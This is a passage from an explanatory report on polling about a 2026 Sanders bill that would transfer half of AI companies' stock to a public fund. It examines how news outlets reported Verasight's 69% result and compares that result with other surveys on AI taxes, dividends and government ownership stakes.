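|---|---|---|
| Would the government buy the stock or get it another way? | A compulsory tax, payable in new shares | A donation of shares |
| Who would choose the companies? | Congress, by taxing those with AI sales above $200 million | Each company would decide whether to join |
| Where would the money come from? | Existing shareholders, who would lose half of their stake | Existing shareholders, who would lose about 5% of theirs |
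| How would the fund earn income? | Dividends, and possibly share sales | Returns on a mix of investments, with no detailed terms |
| What if AI stocks fell? | Smaller payments, and no bailouts from the fund | Smaller payments, unless the fund had already diversified |

The bill specifies which companies would pay, but its sales threshold could discourage startups from growing. OpenAI's offer avoids that problem because no company has to take part. However, the companies most likely to volunteer are those that want something from the government, and a company that expects to grow rapidly without the government's help has the most to lose by giving away stock.

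Neither plan would target its money at people harmed by AI. Sanders has promised equal checks, although Congress could spend the money on services instead. OpenAI also described payments to citizens in general. Paying everyone is simple and popular, but it leaves less money for each person.

A narrower program could pay only displaced workers, whom Goldman Sachs estimates at 15 million over ten years, or 1.5 million a year. If the Sanders fund really could pay out $350 billion a year, each worker displaced that year could get about $233,000, compared with $1,029 per person if everyone got an equal check. A 5% payout from OpenAI's stake would come to about $1,400 per displaced worker.

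A program like that would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI, and employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Schena thinks a fund could be a start, but that it would need consensus, discipline and strong governance to work, all of which he considers scarce in Washington.

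## How did the media and politicians respond to the poll?

Most coverage of the poll followed a CNBC report on July 12, nearly two weeks after Verasight released the results. Technology, human-resources and investment outlets repeated the 69% figure, often with small errors about the people Verasight had surveyed and what it had asked them. Reports that support was rising were a more serious mistake, because a single survey can't show a trend. Sanders cited the 69% as support for his bill, although those respondents hadn't seen his name. The other politicians and executives in the coverage were commenting on the bill or on AI in general, not on the poll.

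### How the story spread

Conor Cawley's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) appeared on the technology site Tech.co on June 29, the day Verasight released its results. The headline closely matches a line in Verasight's release, so the article was probably about the same survey and may have been the first report on it.

Verasight's June 29 release covered the stock transfer last, but the firm also issued a press release that gave it more prominence. In the title, the firm announced "staggering public support" for both AI regulation and "public stock transfers." The technology site Futurism linked to this press release in its article *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026).

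CNBC seems to have set the angle for much of the later coverage. The web address of its report contains the words "majority of US workers support AI fund amid tech layoffs," and later reports also referred to workers and made the link to layoffs. TNW, TechRadar, Landymore and the financial news service Benzinga all credited CNBC or quoted from its report. Benzinga's story appeared on the brokerage site Webull as *Bernie Sanders Says 69% of Americans Back His Plan for Public Ownership*.

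The poll also reached readers outside the United States. Webull's Australian site carried the Benzinga story, and Human Resources Director ran Tilo's article in both its American and New Zealand editions. The New Zealand version compared the American debate with one in South Korea, where Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said the public must share in the benefits of AI. Unionized workers at Samsung had recently won a bonus for the company's chip division, funded with 10.5% of operating profit and paid in shares. That deal gives AI's gains to one company's workers, while the Sanders bill would spread them across the whole population.

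### How accurate were the reports?

Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* was one of the most accurate reports. It kept Verasight's word "require," printed the Sanders version of the question in full, and reported the 64% result. The table compares it with five other reports.

| Report | Sample size given | Word for the transfer | Respondents described as | Gives the 64% |
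|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNW | 1,690 | "forcing" | US adults | No |
| Tilo | 1,690 | "transfer" | American adults, employees | Yes |
| Gizmodo | None | "require" | Americans | Yes |
| TechRadar, July 13 | 1,690 | "forced" | US citizens | Yes |
| Webull | 1,690 | "requiring" | US adults | No |
| InvestmentNews | None | "requiring" | Americans | Yes |

Four of the six reports gave 1,690 as the number of people surveyed and didn't explain that only 849 of them had answered the version of the question that produced the 69% figure. Landymore rounded the number to 1,700. This mistake was easy to make because Verasight said in its June 29 release that it had randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions, but gave only the total sample size. Reporters had to open the full results to find the 849 figure.

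Respondents read that a bill would "require" companies to transfer stock. The word "force" fairly describes what a compulsory tax does, but it sounds harsher than "require", and some people who supported requiring a transfer might have opposed forcing one. Futurism's phrase "seizing wealth" is even further from the poll's wording.

TNW criticized the poll's wording, warning that people would answer differently if asked whether companies should be "forced" to transfer stock than if asked about the trade-offs. Verasight never used the word "forced", which would more likely have lowered support than raised it. But TNW's broader complaint is sound, because the question left out the trade-offs.

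Verasight described "a fund owned by the American public," but TNW, Gizmodo, TechRadar and Webull all called it a sovereign wealth fund. Respondents hadn't seen that term, and some wouldn't have known it. Webull also gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the companies involved, names that weren't in the stock-transfer question.

Tilo reported widespread support "from employees," and Landymore attributed the 69% to "US employees." But Verasight also surveyed retired people, students and the unemployed, and it has published no separate results for people with jobs. TechRadar's phrase "US citizens" is also slightly inaccurate, because Verasight required only that respondents live in the United States.

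Calling the respondents workers probably didn't distort the result much. Most retired people are 65 or older, the least supportive age group. Weighting the three younger groups by their approximate shares of the population gives about 71% support among adults under 65. Not all of them work, but there is little reason to think the figure for workers was far from 69%.

Tilo's article rounded the 69% up to "nearly 70%," and other coverage rounded it up to "nearly seven in 10." Schena was a little more careful and wrote "about seven in 10 Americans who were asked this question." Gizmodo and TechRadar rounded down to "over two-thirds," which is close to the 66.5% average of the two versions, though neither outlet was averaging them.

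TechRadar and Tilo both reported that 89% wanted companies to disclose the results of "all internal safety testing." Verasight had asked only about testing of companies' most powerful systems, so the phrase makes the rule sound much broader. The identical wording suggests the two writers relied on the same intermediate source rather than the questionnaire.

Tilo also wrote that 30% of respondents trusted the US government more than "prominent AI developers" to judge whether a model was safe. Verasight had named only Anthropic, and Tilo left out that more than half had no opinion.

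### Reports that support was growing

TechRadar's July 13 headline described a "surge in support." InvestmentNews then reported that public support "grows," and on July 17 TechRadar published a second article on the poll, Christian Cawley's *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (2026). Tilo's headline described a collapse of trust in corporations.

Verasight measured public opinion only once, so its poll could not show a rise or a collapse. TechRadar supported its claim of a surge by citing more than 166,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2026, a forecast that the number would reach 312,000 by the end of the year, and rising electricity prices near data centers. These are reasons support might have grown, but TechRadar had no earlier poll to show that it did. InvestmentNews and Tilo gave no earlier figure either.

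Journalists were reporting growing support before Verasight had any results. On June 18, the day the survey opened, Fortune (2026) wrote that the principle behind the Sanders bill was "gaining popularity," giving as its example Sam Altman's support for a smaller public stake than Sanders wanted. The poll's results fit that account. Journalists may well have been right about the trend, but the poll added only one data point.

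TNW's claim that public ownership was a fringe idea until recently is also doubtful, because Altman, the head of a leading AI company, backed a large public stake five years before the poll. InvestmentNews recalled his 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything," which proposed an "American Equity Fund." Companies above a certain valuation would have contributed shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and every adult would have received cash and company stock. If companies had issued new shares for this, their original owners would have been left with half after about 28 years, whereas the Sanders bill would leave them with half immediately.

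### Reports of the Sanders version

Gizmodo, TechRadar, Tilo and InvestmentNews all deserve credit for including the 64% figure, which is less flattering but probably more relevant to the actual bill. However, two of them described it misleadingly. Tilo wrote that support "barely wavered" when the policy was linked to Sanders, and InvestmentNews that it "remained" at a healthy majority. Each version of the question went to a separate group, but this wording could easily lead a reader to think that the same people reconsidered after hearing Sanders' name.

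TechRadar concluded from the small difference that the desire to redistribute AI wealth was bipartisan. The overall percentages can't show that, because a 5-point drop could be spread evenly across the parties or concentrated in one. Verasight's party figures suggest most of it came from Republicans. InvestmentNews reached a similar conclusion about broad appeal, and also called Sanders a Democrat. He is an independent, though he ran for president as a Democrat.

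Gizmodo, unlike the other outlets, reported that strong support was 3 points higher in the version that named Sanders. This is correct, but the difference has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so it may be due to chance. Gizmodo also called the plan "overwhelmingly popular," which overstates its support, since only 21% of those who read the version that didn't name him supported it strongly.

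### Benjamin Leff's claim of agreement between the parties

The press repeated two statements by Leff, Verasight's chief executive. In the broader one, which Tilo quoted, Leff said that Democrats and Republicans alike clearly wanted the federal government to oversee AI, companies to answer for its safety, and everyone in the country to share in the economic benefits. He also said they wanted "absolute transparency."

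Verasight published good evidence for this on safety. Republicans were within 4 points of Democrats on all three proposed rules, and at least 80% of each party supported every one. "Absolute transparency" is an exaggeration, though, because respondents were judging a rule about test results for the most powerful systems. They might have been less keen to make companies reveal how their models work.

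Leff's claim about economic benefits rests only on the stock-transfer question, where the evidence is weaker than on safety. A majority of Republicans supported the transfer only when the question didn't name Sanders, and even then their support was 23 points lower than Democrats'. That is still notable Republican support for taking half of an industry's stock. But Leff combined this result with the near-unanimous results on safety in one sentence, which made the agreement on ownership sound much firmer than it was. Neither Tilo nor InvestmentNews, which paraphrased him, gave the party figures readers needed to judge the claim.

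Leff also told CNBC that the public sees "AI Sovereign funds" as a way to return the industry's gains to society. TNW was skeptical, remarking that "that framing is doing a lot of work." Its skepticism was justified, because Verasight didn't ask people for their reasons, what they thought of sovereign wealth funds, or whether they had heard of them. Some respondents may have wanted a share of the gains, and others may have wanted to punish or control the companies.

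### What commentators concluded

TNW drew the most ambitious conclusion from the poll, writing that the question was no longer whether the public would get a claim on AI's gains, "only what form the claim takes." It called this a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as politically acceptable.

The poll only weakly supports TNW's conclusion. Verasight offered respondents one form of public claim and no alternatives, so it couldn't find out which form they preferred. About three in ten opposed the transfer, and they may have opposed any public stake. Evidence from outside the poll supports the conclusion better, such as the interest in smaller stakes from President Trump and OpenAI. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also listed "sharing the AI wealth" among the six priorities of his AI Accountability Agenda. TNW was more cautious elsewhere in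 the article, writing that polling "captures the resentment better than it captures the remedy," which seems closer to what a one-sentence question can show.

InvestmentNews wrote that the conversation was moving beyond AI's risks and toward sharing its gains, but the survey hardly supports this. Respondents agreed much more on safety rules than on the stock transfer, and about half were very concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The shift was in the coverage, as journalists led with the stock transfer after Verasight had led with safety. InvestmentNews noted more convincingly that interest in the question went beyond Sanders, citing a February speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. He said the government might have to rethink the social safety net if AI replaced workers faster than new jobs appeared.

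An opinion article carried by the financial site ZeroHedge took the result as a sign of zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only if another loses. The stock transfer is close to zero-sum at first, because every share the fund gained would dilute the existing owners. But someone could support it without believing that the whole economy works that way, for example because they expect AI to create enormous new wealth and want the public to own part of it.

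The answers to Verasight's other questions show little sign that the public sees AI as purely zero-sum. Sixty-one percent were very or somewhat excited about AI's benefits for scientific research, and 57% about those for health care. But 60% disagreed that AI was having a positive impact on society overall. Verasight hasn't published how these groups answered the stock-transfer question, so the link to zero-sum thinking is a guess.

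### Sanders' use of the poll

Webull reported that Sanders shared the CNBC report on X on July 13 and wrote that "69% of Americans support my bill" to give the public half of the AI companies. The 69% came from the version of the question that mentioned only "a Senator." When Verasight told people that the proposal was Sanders's, 64% supported it, which would have been a more accurate figure for him to quote.

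Sanders also described the proposal more gently than Verasight had. Verasight asked respondents about a law that would "require" companies to transfer stock, while Sanders wrote of a bill to "give" the public a stake. Several news outlets had used a stronger word, "force."

Webull followed this with a section headed "Sacks, Musk And Vance React To AI Ownership Plan." Their comments were about public ownership, not the poll. David Sacks had attacked the plan on June 5, Vice President JD Vance had discussed public stakes in June, and Elon Musk had said that direct cash payments would be better. David Schwartz, the chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, also objected to the proposal, not the survey, when he called the plan an attack on free speech.

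Much of the criticism predated the survey. On June 2, the Indian news site ThePrint reported in *Bernie Sanders wants US public to own 50% of AI stock* (2026) that critics were already comparing Sanders to Stalin. Axios raised its practical objections on June 18, before Verasight had finished collecting answers. These critics couldn't have been responding to the poll's findings, and respondents who followed the news could have heard some of the objections before they answered.

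Sanders is the only politician the July reports show using the poll. Gizmodo, TNW, Tilo, InvestmentNews, Webull and TechRadar's first article quote no response to it from an AI company, another member of Congress or a candidate in the November midterms. Candidates may have used the 69% figure later in the campaign, months after those articles were published.

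## Do other polls find the same?

In other polls, most Americans also want a share of the money AI makes, but far fewer support government ownership of companies. In polls from 2026, between 59% and 74% backed taxing AI companies to pay for various programs, and 65% thought everyone should benefit directly from AI wealth. In July, only 19% approved of the government owning parts of US companies. These polls were about taxes, dividends and government stakes, so they only indirectly test Verasight's finding that 69% supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund.

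### Verasight's checklist

Verasight had run another AI survey two weeks earlier, after Sanders announced his plan but before he introduced the bill. From June 3 to 8, it showed 1,000 US adults a list and told them to check every policy they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt "to address AI." Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gives the results:

| Policy | Checked by |
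|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centers, and pay the revenue to all Americans as a dividend | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks and other incentives for data centers | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan payments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

The dividend led retraining by 2.6 points, but the margin of error for a gap between two items on the same list is about 4 points, so the two may be tied. Verasight states a margin of 3.1 points for the survey, the figure for a simple random sample of 1,000. If this survey had the same design effect as the later June survey, the margin would be about 3.7 points. Verasight also didn't weight this sample by party or past vote, as it did with the later one, so it may have included too many people from one party.

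The 39.9% and 69% results aren't directly comparable, because a checklist almost always gives lower figures than a question that makes people support or oppose each idea. Someone who mildly approves of a policy will probably say "somewhat support" if asked about it directly, but may leave the box blank on a checklist. So may people who have no opinion, skim the list, or feel they have checked enough. The blanks therefore include both opponents and people who weren't interested enough to check the box.

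Verasight's instruction was also a stricter test than a question about support, because a person can support a policy without wanting to ask a politician for it.

The seven percentages add up to about 200, so respondents checked about two boxes on average. The six active policies averaged 32%, so 39.9% is relatively high for this list. It also falls between the 21% who strongly supported the stock transfer in the unnamed version and the 69% who supported it at all, which is roughly what we would expect if people with strong views check boxes and people with mild views often don't.

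The 39.9% is probably closer to a minimum for support of the tax and dividend than to an estimate of total support. Support would reach 69% if just under half of the people who left the box blank said yes to a direct question. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it.

The list had no option for public ownership or a transfer of stock. People who wanted either might have chosen the dividend as the closest option. The dividend option also combined a tax with a payment, so some people may have checked it because they wanted AI companies to pay more and didn't much care where the money went.

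### Sharing AI wealth in principle

Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls the public on how companies should behave, asked about the principle behind all these plans. Its newsletter from around June 2026, *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, reports that 65% said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. The newsletter doesn't give the sample size or the exact question.

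This result is no higher than Verasight's, which is a little surprising. The principle doesn't specify who would pay or how much, so it should be easier to accept than a law that takes half of a company. Just Capital's respondents may have been able to say they were unsure, which would have lowered the figure.

Seventy-five percent of Democrats agreed with the principle, as did 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. The 13-point gap between the parties is smaller than the 23-point gap on the stock transfer. If the three groups are equal in size, these figures average about 65%, which fits the total better than Verasight's party figures fit the 69%. Puzzlingly, independents were the least supportive group here, but 77% of them supported the stock transfer.

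Agreement was highest among people aged 25 to 44, at 78% to 80%. They are about a third of adults, which implies that about 58% of other adults agreed.

Just Capital then asked how to share the wealth. Nearly every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. This makes it more likely that some of Verasight's 69% would have chosen something other than stock if given the option.

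The exception was the youngest group, which leaned toward public ownership stakes, wealth funds, share transfers, worker retraining and AI safety. Just Capital concludes in its newsletter that young people want a stake in the future rather than a check. That fits the 81% support for the stock transfer among people under 30. But retraining and AI safety don't involve ownership, so the preference for ownership may be weaker than Just Capital suggests.

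An earlier survey shows that even before Sanders proposed anything, people wanted companies to share AI's gains. The Harris Poll questioned 1,000 US adults from April 20 to 27 for Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026). Respondents ranked their priorities for companies' AI profits, and 63% put reinvestment in the workforce in their top three, while 57% chose lower prices. The 105 corporate leaders who answered the same question most often chose research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%).

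Fifty-eight percent of the public also said that more than 5% of a company's AI investment, not counting infrastructure, should go to supporting displaced workers. Only 17% of the corporate leaders agreed.

Neither of these ideas would change who owns the companies. Most respondents (70%) expected AI to be good for society on balance within five years, but 72% said it benefits shareholders and only 32% said it benefits workers. People who see the gains going to shareholders could reasonably want higher wages, lower prices or shares of their own, and the April survey didn't ask them to choose among these.

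### Taxes and what they pay for

Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, asked voters about taxing AI companies for four different purposes and posted the results in July 2026:

| Use of the tax | Support |
|---|---|
| Job training for displaced workers | 74% |
| A program to create jobs | 74% |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | 70% |
| Universal basic income | 59% |

All four proposals taxed AI companies, so the 15-point drop from training to basic income must come mostly from how the government would spend the money. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is the closest of the four to Sanders' checks. But the name suggests enough money to live on, and many people already have opinions about it, so a $1,000 check once a year might poll better.

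In Verasight's checklist, by contrast, the dividend came out slightly ahead of training. But the dividend was the only one of the top three options that also taxed AI companies. Data for Progress attached the tax to every option, so its results are better evidence of how people want to spend the money. The New Republic reported a similar preference for training among working-class Americans in a poll for Working Families Power, an organizing and research group. Respondents wanted a massive retraining program, funded partly by a tax on large corporations that replace workers with AI. The evidence is mixed, though, because cash was the first choice in Just Capital's newsletter poll.

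Retraining gives a rough idea of how much a checklist lowers measured support. It got 37% on Verasight's checklist, compared with 74% from Data for Progress and 65% in Just Capital's April survey, which asked about public retraining programs. Direct questions therefore drew 1.7 to 2 times as much support. If the same ratio held for the tax and dividend, its 39.9% would correspond to about 70% to 79% on a direct question.

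This calculation is crude because the questions and samples differ, and the 59% for basic income suggests that it is too generous. Still, it shows that a policy can have majority support even when fewer than 40% of respondents pick it from a checklist.

### Policies tested against objections

The large study by CSAIP and Blue Rose Research was a harder test because respondents read an argument against each policy as well as one for it. The 79 policies it tested included a US sovereign wealth fund, payments to people for their data ("data dividends"), and wage insurance. CSAIP published the results in late August 2026.

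CSAIP reports net support, which is the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. Respondents had to take a side, so a net score of +40 means 70% supported a policy and 30% opposed it. The top 12 policies all scored at least +40, and 48 of the 79 scored at least +15, which is about 58% support.

On the same scale, Verasight's stock-transfer question scored +37 without Sanders's name and +28 with it. Either score would have ranked somewhere between 13th and 48th on CSAIP's list. The stock transfer would probably really rank lower, since Verasight's respondents hadn't read any objections. Income support, which would presumably include direct payments, trailed jobs and training by a clear margin, as ownership did.

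CSAIP's counts also show that people don't automatically support a policy because it is about AI. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support. Since 61 of all 79 had more supporters than opponents, this implies that 30 of the 31 policies that didn't mention AI were popular. The AI policies may have done worse because they were less familiar, while people have had years to get used to ideas like public health coverage, which CSAIP included as a baseline.

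Seventeen of the 48 AI policies failed to win a majority. This is mildly reassuring about the polls in general, because nearly all of the policies should have won one if people simply approved of anything that sounded like a response to AI.

CSAIP develops policies for sharing AI's gains, so it has an interest in finding that they are popular. But it also warns that it would be hard to win public support for some policies large enough to match the problem. A fund that takes half of an industry's stock is a larger policy than most.

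### Government stakes in companies

The least encouraging results for Sanders come from polls about the government owning parts of companies outside AI. Pollsters began asking about this in August 2025, when the Trump administration took a stake in Intel.

Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reports the results of Scott Rasmussen's online survey of 1,000 registered voters on August 25 and 26. In the survey, 23% called it appropriate for the federal government to acquire "a significant ownership stake" in a private business, and 56% disapproved.

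The same voters viewed the Intel deal more favorably, with 43% in favor and 38% opposed. Some evidently disliked the general practice but accepted this exception. Still, more voters were strongly opposed (19%) than strongly in favor (14%). Voters also wanted the government to sell the stock as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%. Sanders' fund would be permanent, and it would lose its influence if it sold its shares.

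A second poll, three days earlier, seemed to show the opposite. Plymouth Union Public Research found that 62% favored government stakes in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support, according to The Washington Times. The sample was 600 people, weighted to resemble midterm election voters.

The difference between 23% and 62% is far too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is only about 5 points. The wording is a much better explanation. Rasmussen asked about "a private company" and gave no reason for the government to own part of it, while Plymouth Union's question gave two, national security and the use of taxpayers' money. Many people seem to think the public should get something back when it has paid for part of a company's success. Sanders makes a similar argument about training data, but Verasight's question didn't mention it.

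Plymouth Union's poll also found that 71% agreed the United States should retaliate in kind against China, which makes foreign companies work with partners that have ties to its government. That question doesn't measure support for government stakes, because a person could agree with retaliating and still not want Washington to own any of Intel.

Opinion had barely changed by July 2026. International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026) describes a CNBC poll in which 19% supported the government taking partial ownership of US companies, 49% opposed it and 32% were undecided. CNBC published the results on July 20, eight days after it reported on the Verasight survey.

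Among people who had an opinion, approval of government stakes was almost the same in both polls, at 29% in August 2025 and 28% in July 2026. Between the polls, the value of the government's Intel stake rose from $8.9 billion to $42 billion. This large profit apparently did little to make government stakes popular, although one poll covered registered voters and the other covered Americans in general.

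### Why support fell from 69% to 19%

Unlike Verasight's poll, CNBC's let respondents say they were undecided, but that explains only part of the difference. Even if every undecided respondent had supported government ownership, support would have been 51%, still 18 points below Verasight's result.

The rest must come mainly from differences in what the questions described. CNBC asked about companies in general, and Verasight asked only about AI companies, which many people distrust. CNBC's question described the government as the owner, while Verasight's described a fund "owned by the American public." The government had also spent public money on most of its stakes, whereas companies would give Sanders' fund their shares for free. These polls can't show which difference mattered most.

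Party loyalty probably played a part too, because government stakes were by then Trump's policy. The parties have changed places depending on whose plan people were judging:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes in subsidized security companies, August 2025 | 49% | 52% | 83% |
| Everyone should benefit from AI wealth, mid-2026 | 75% | 57% | 62% |
| Stock transfer proposed by "a Senator," June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 59% |
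| Stock transfer proposed by Sanders, June 2026 | Not published | Not published | 48% |

(The 49% assumes that every Democrat who didn't oppose the stakes supported them. The Washington Times gives only the 51% who were against.)

In August 2025, Republicans were 34 points more supportive of the Intel deal than Democrats. Ten months later, Democrats were 23 points more supportive of the stock transfer than Republicans, even though it would go much further than the Intel deal. Republicans who call government ownership socialism in principle may still like it when their own president does it. In a poll on the Intel stake by the consultancy FGS Global, only 8% of Republicans worried about a shift toward socialism, and 25% had none of the listed concerns. Among Democrats, 46% worried about political conditions attached to the deal, compared with 19% of Republicans.

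FGS Global also told respondents that Sanders and the investor Mark Cuban supported the Intel deal. This barely changed Democrats' views but strengthened support among some Republicans. In Verasight's experiment, Sanders' name seemed to reduce Republican support. The results are compatible because Sanders was endorsing Trump's policy in one case and proposing his own in the other. Republicans may treat his name mostly as a clue to which side a plan belongs to.

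### Full public ownership

A more radical option than Sanders' is for the public to own and run AI outright. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports a September poll of Democratic voters by the Center for Strategic Politics. A large majority supported public ownership and operation of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railroads. For AI, far more supported it than opposed. People's Policy Project favors public ownership, and the person who commissioned the poll wrote the essay. But the essay doesn't describe the support for AI as a majority, so many Democrats probably had no opinion.

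This is consistent with the 82% of Democrats who supported the stock transfer. The transfer would take only half of each company, so it should be more popular than a complete takeover. But the poll can't show what Republicans or independents think. People's Policy Project cites the June survey as proof that Sanders' plan is "incredibly popular across the political spectrum." That is hard to reconcile with 48% support among Republicans who saw his name.

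The essay gives a sensible reason why so few polls ask about public ownership. Surveys are expensive, so pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent, and a public takeover of half the AI industry wasn't prominent until June 2026.

Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a more distant scenario, in which AI and robots do almost all paid work, and asked who should own the machines. Ramamurti concludes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that people want the gains shared broadly and equally. But even in that extreme case, no answer on ownership won a majority. The results also don't show that people want to transfer any stock now, while most of them still have jobs.

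Outside the United States, CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* draws on a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about what they want from AI wealth. An average of about 16 people per country is far too few to compare American opinion with any other country's.

### The polls compared

The table lists the proposals from least to most demanding, judged by how much money or ownership would change hands. The order is partly a matter of opinion, especially in the middle.

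| Proposal | Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits directly from AI wealth | Just Capital, mid-2026 | Americans | 65% agree |
| Tax AI companies for job training | Data for Progress, July 2026 | Voters | 74% support |
| Tax AI companies for a basic income | Data for Progress, July 2026 | Voters | 59% support |
| Tax AI companies and data centers for a dividend | Verasight, June 3–8, 2026 | 1,000 adults | 39.9% checked it |
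| Government stake in Intel | Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | 43% for, 38% against |
| Government stakes in subsidized security companies | Plymouth Union, August 2025 | 600, weighted to midterm voters | 62% for |
| Partial government ownership of US companies | CNBC, July 2026 | Americans | 19% for, 49% against |
| "Significant" government stake in a private company | Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | 23% for, 56% against |
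| Half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | Verasight, June 18–19, 2026 | 849 adults (unnamed), 841 (Sanders) | 69% for (unnamed), 64% (Sanders) |
| Public ownership and operation of AI | Center for Strategic Politics, September 2026 | Democratic voters | More for than against |

Support doesn't fall steadily down the table, as it would if people cared mainly about how much a proposal would take. The transfer of half the stock is the second most demanding proposal, but only the tax for job training got more support.

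The results fit better with an explanation based on who pays and why. Apart from the checklist, every poll of voters or the general public that asked about AI companies paying or sharing their wealth found support between 59% and 74%. Government ownership without a stated reason got about 20%. Support was two or three times as high when the question gave a reason or named a deal that voters had just heard about.

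Given this pattern, Verasight's respondents probably took the question to be more about making AI companies share their wealth than about who should own them. The 69% figure is similar to what other pollsters found when they asked about taxing the same companies. Opponents of the bill would have good reason to talk about "government ownership" instead, since poll results on that subject are much closer to their position.
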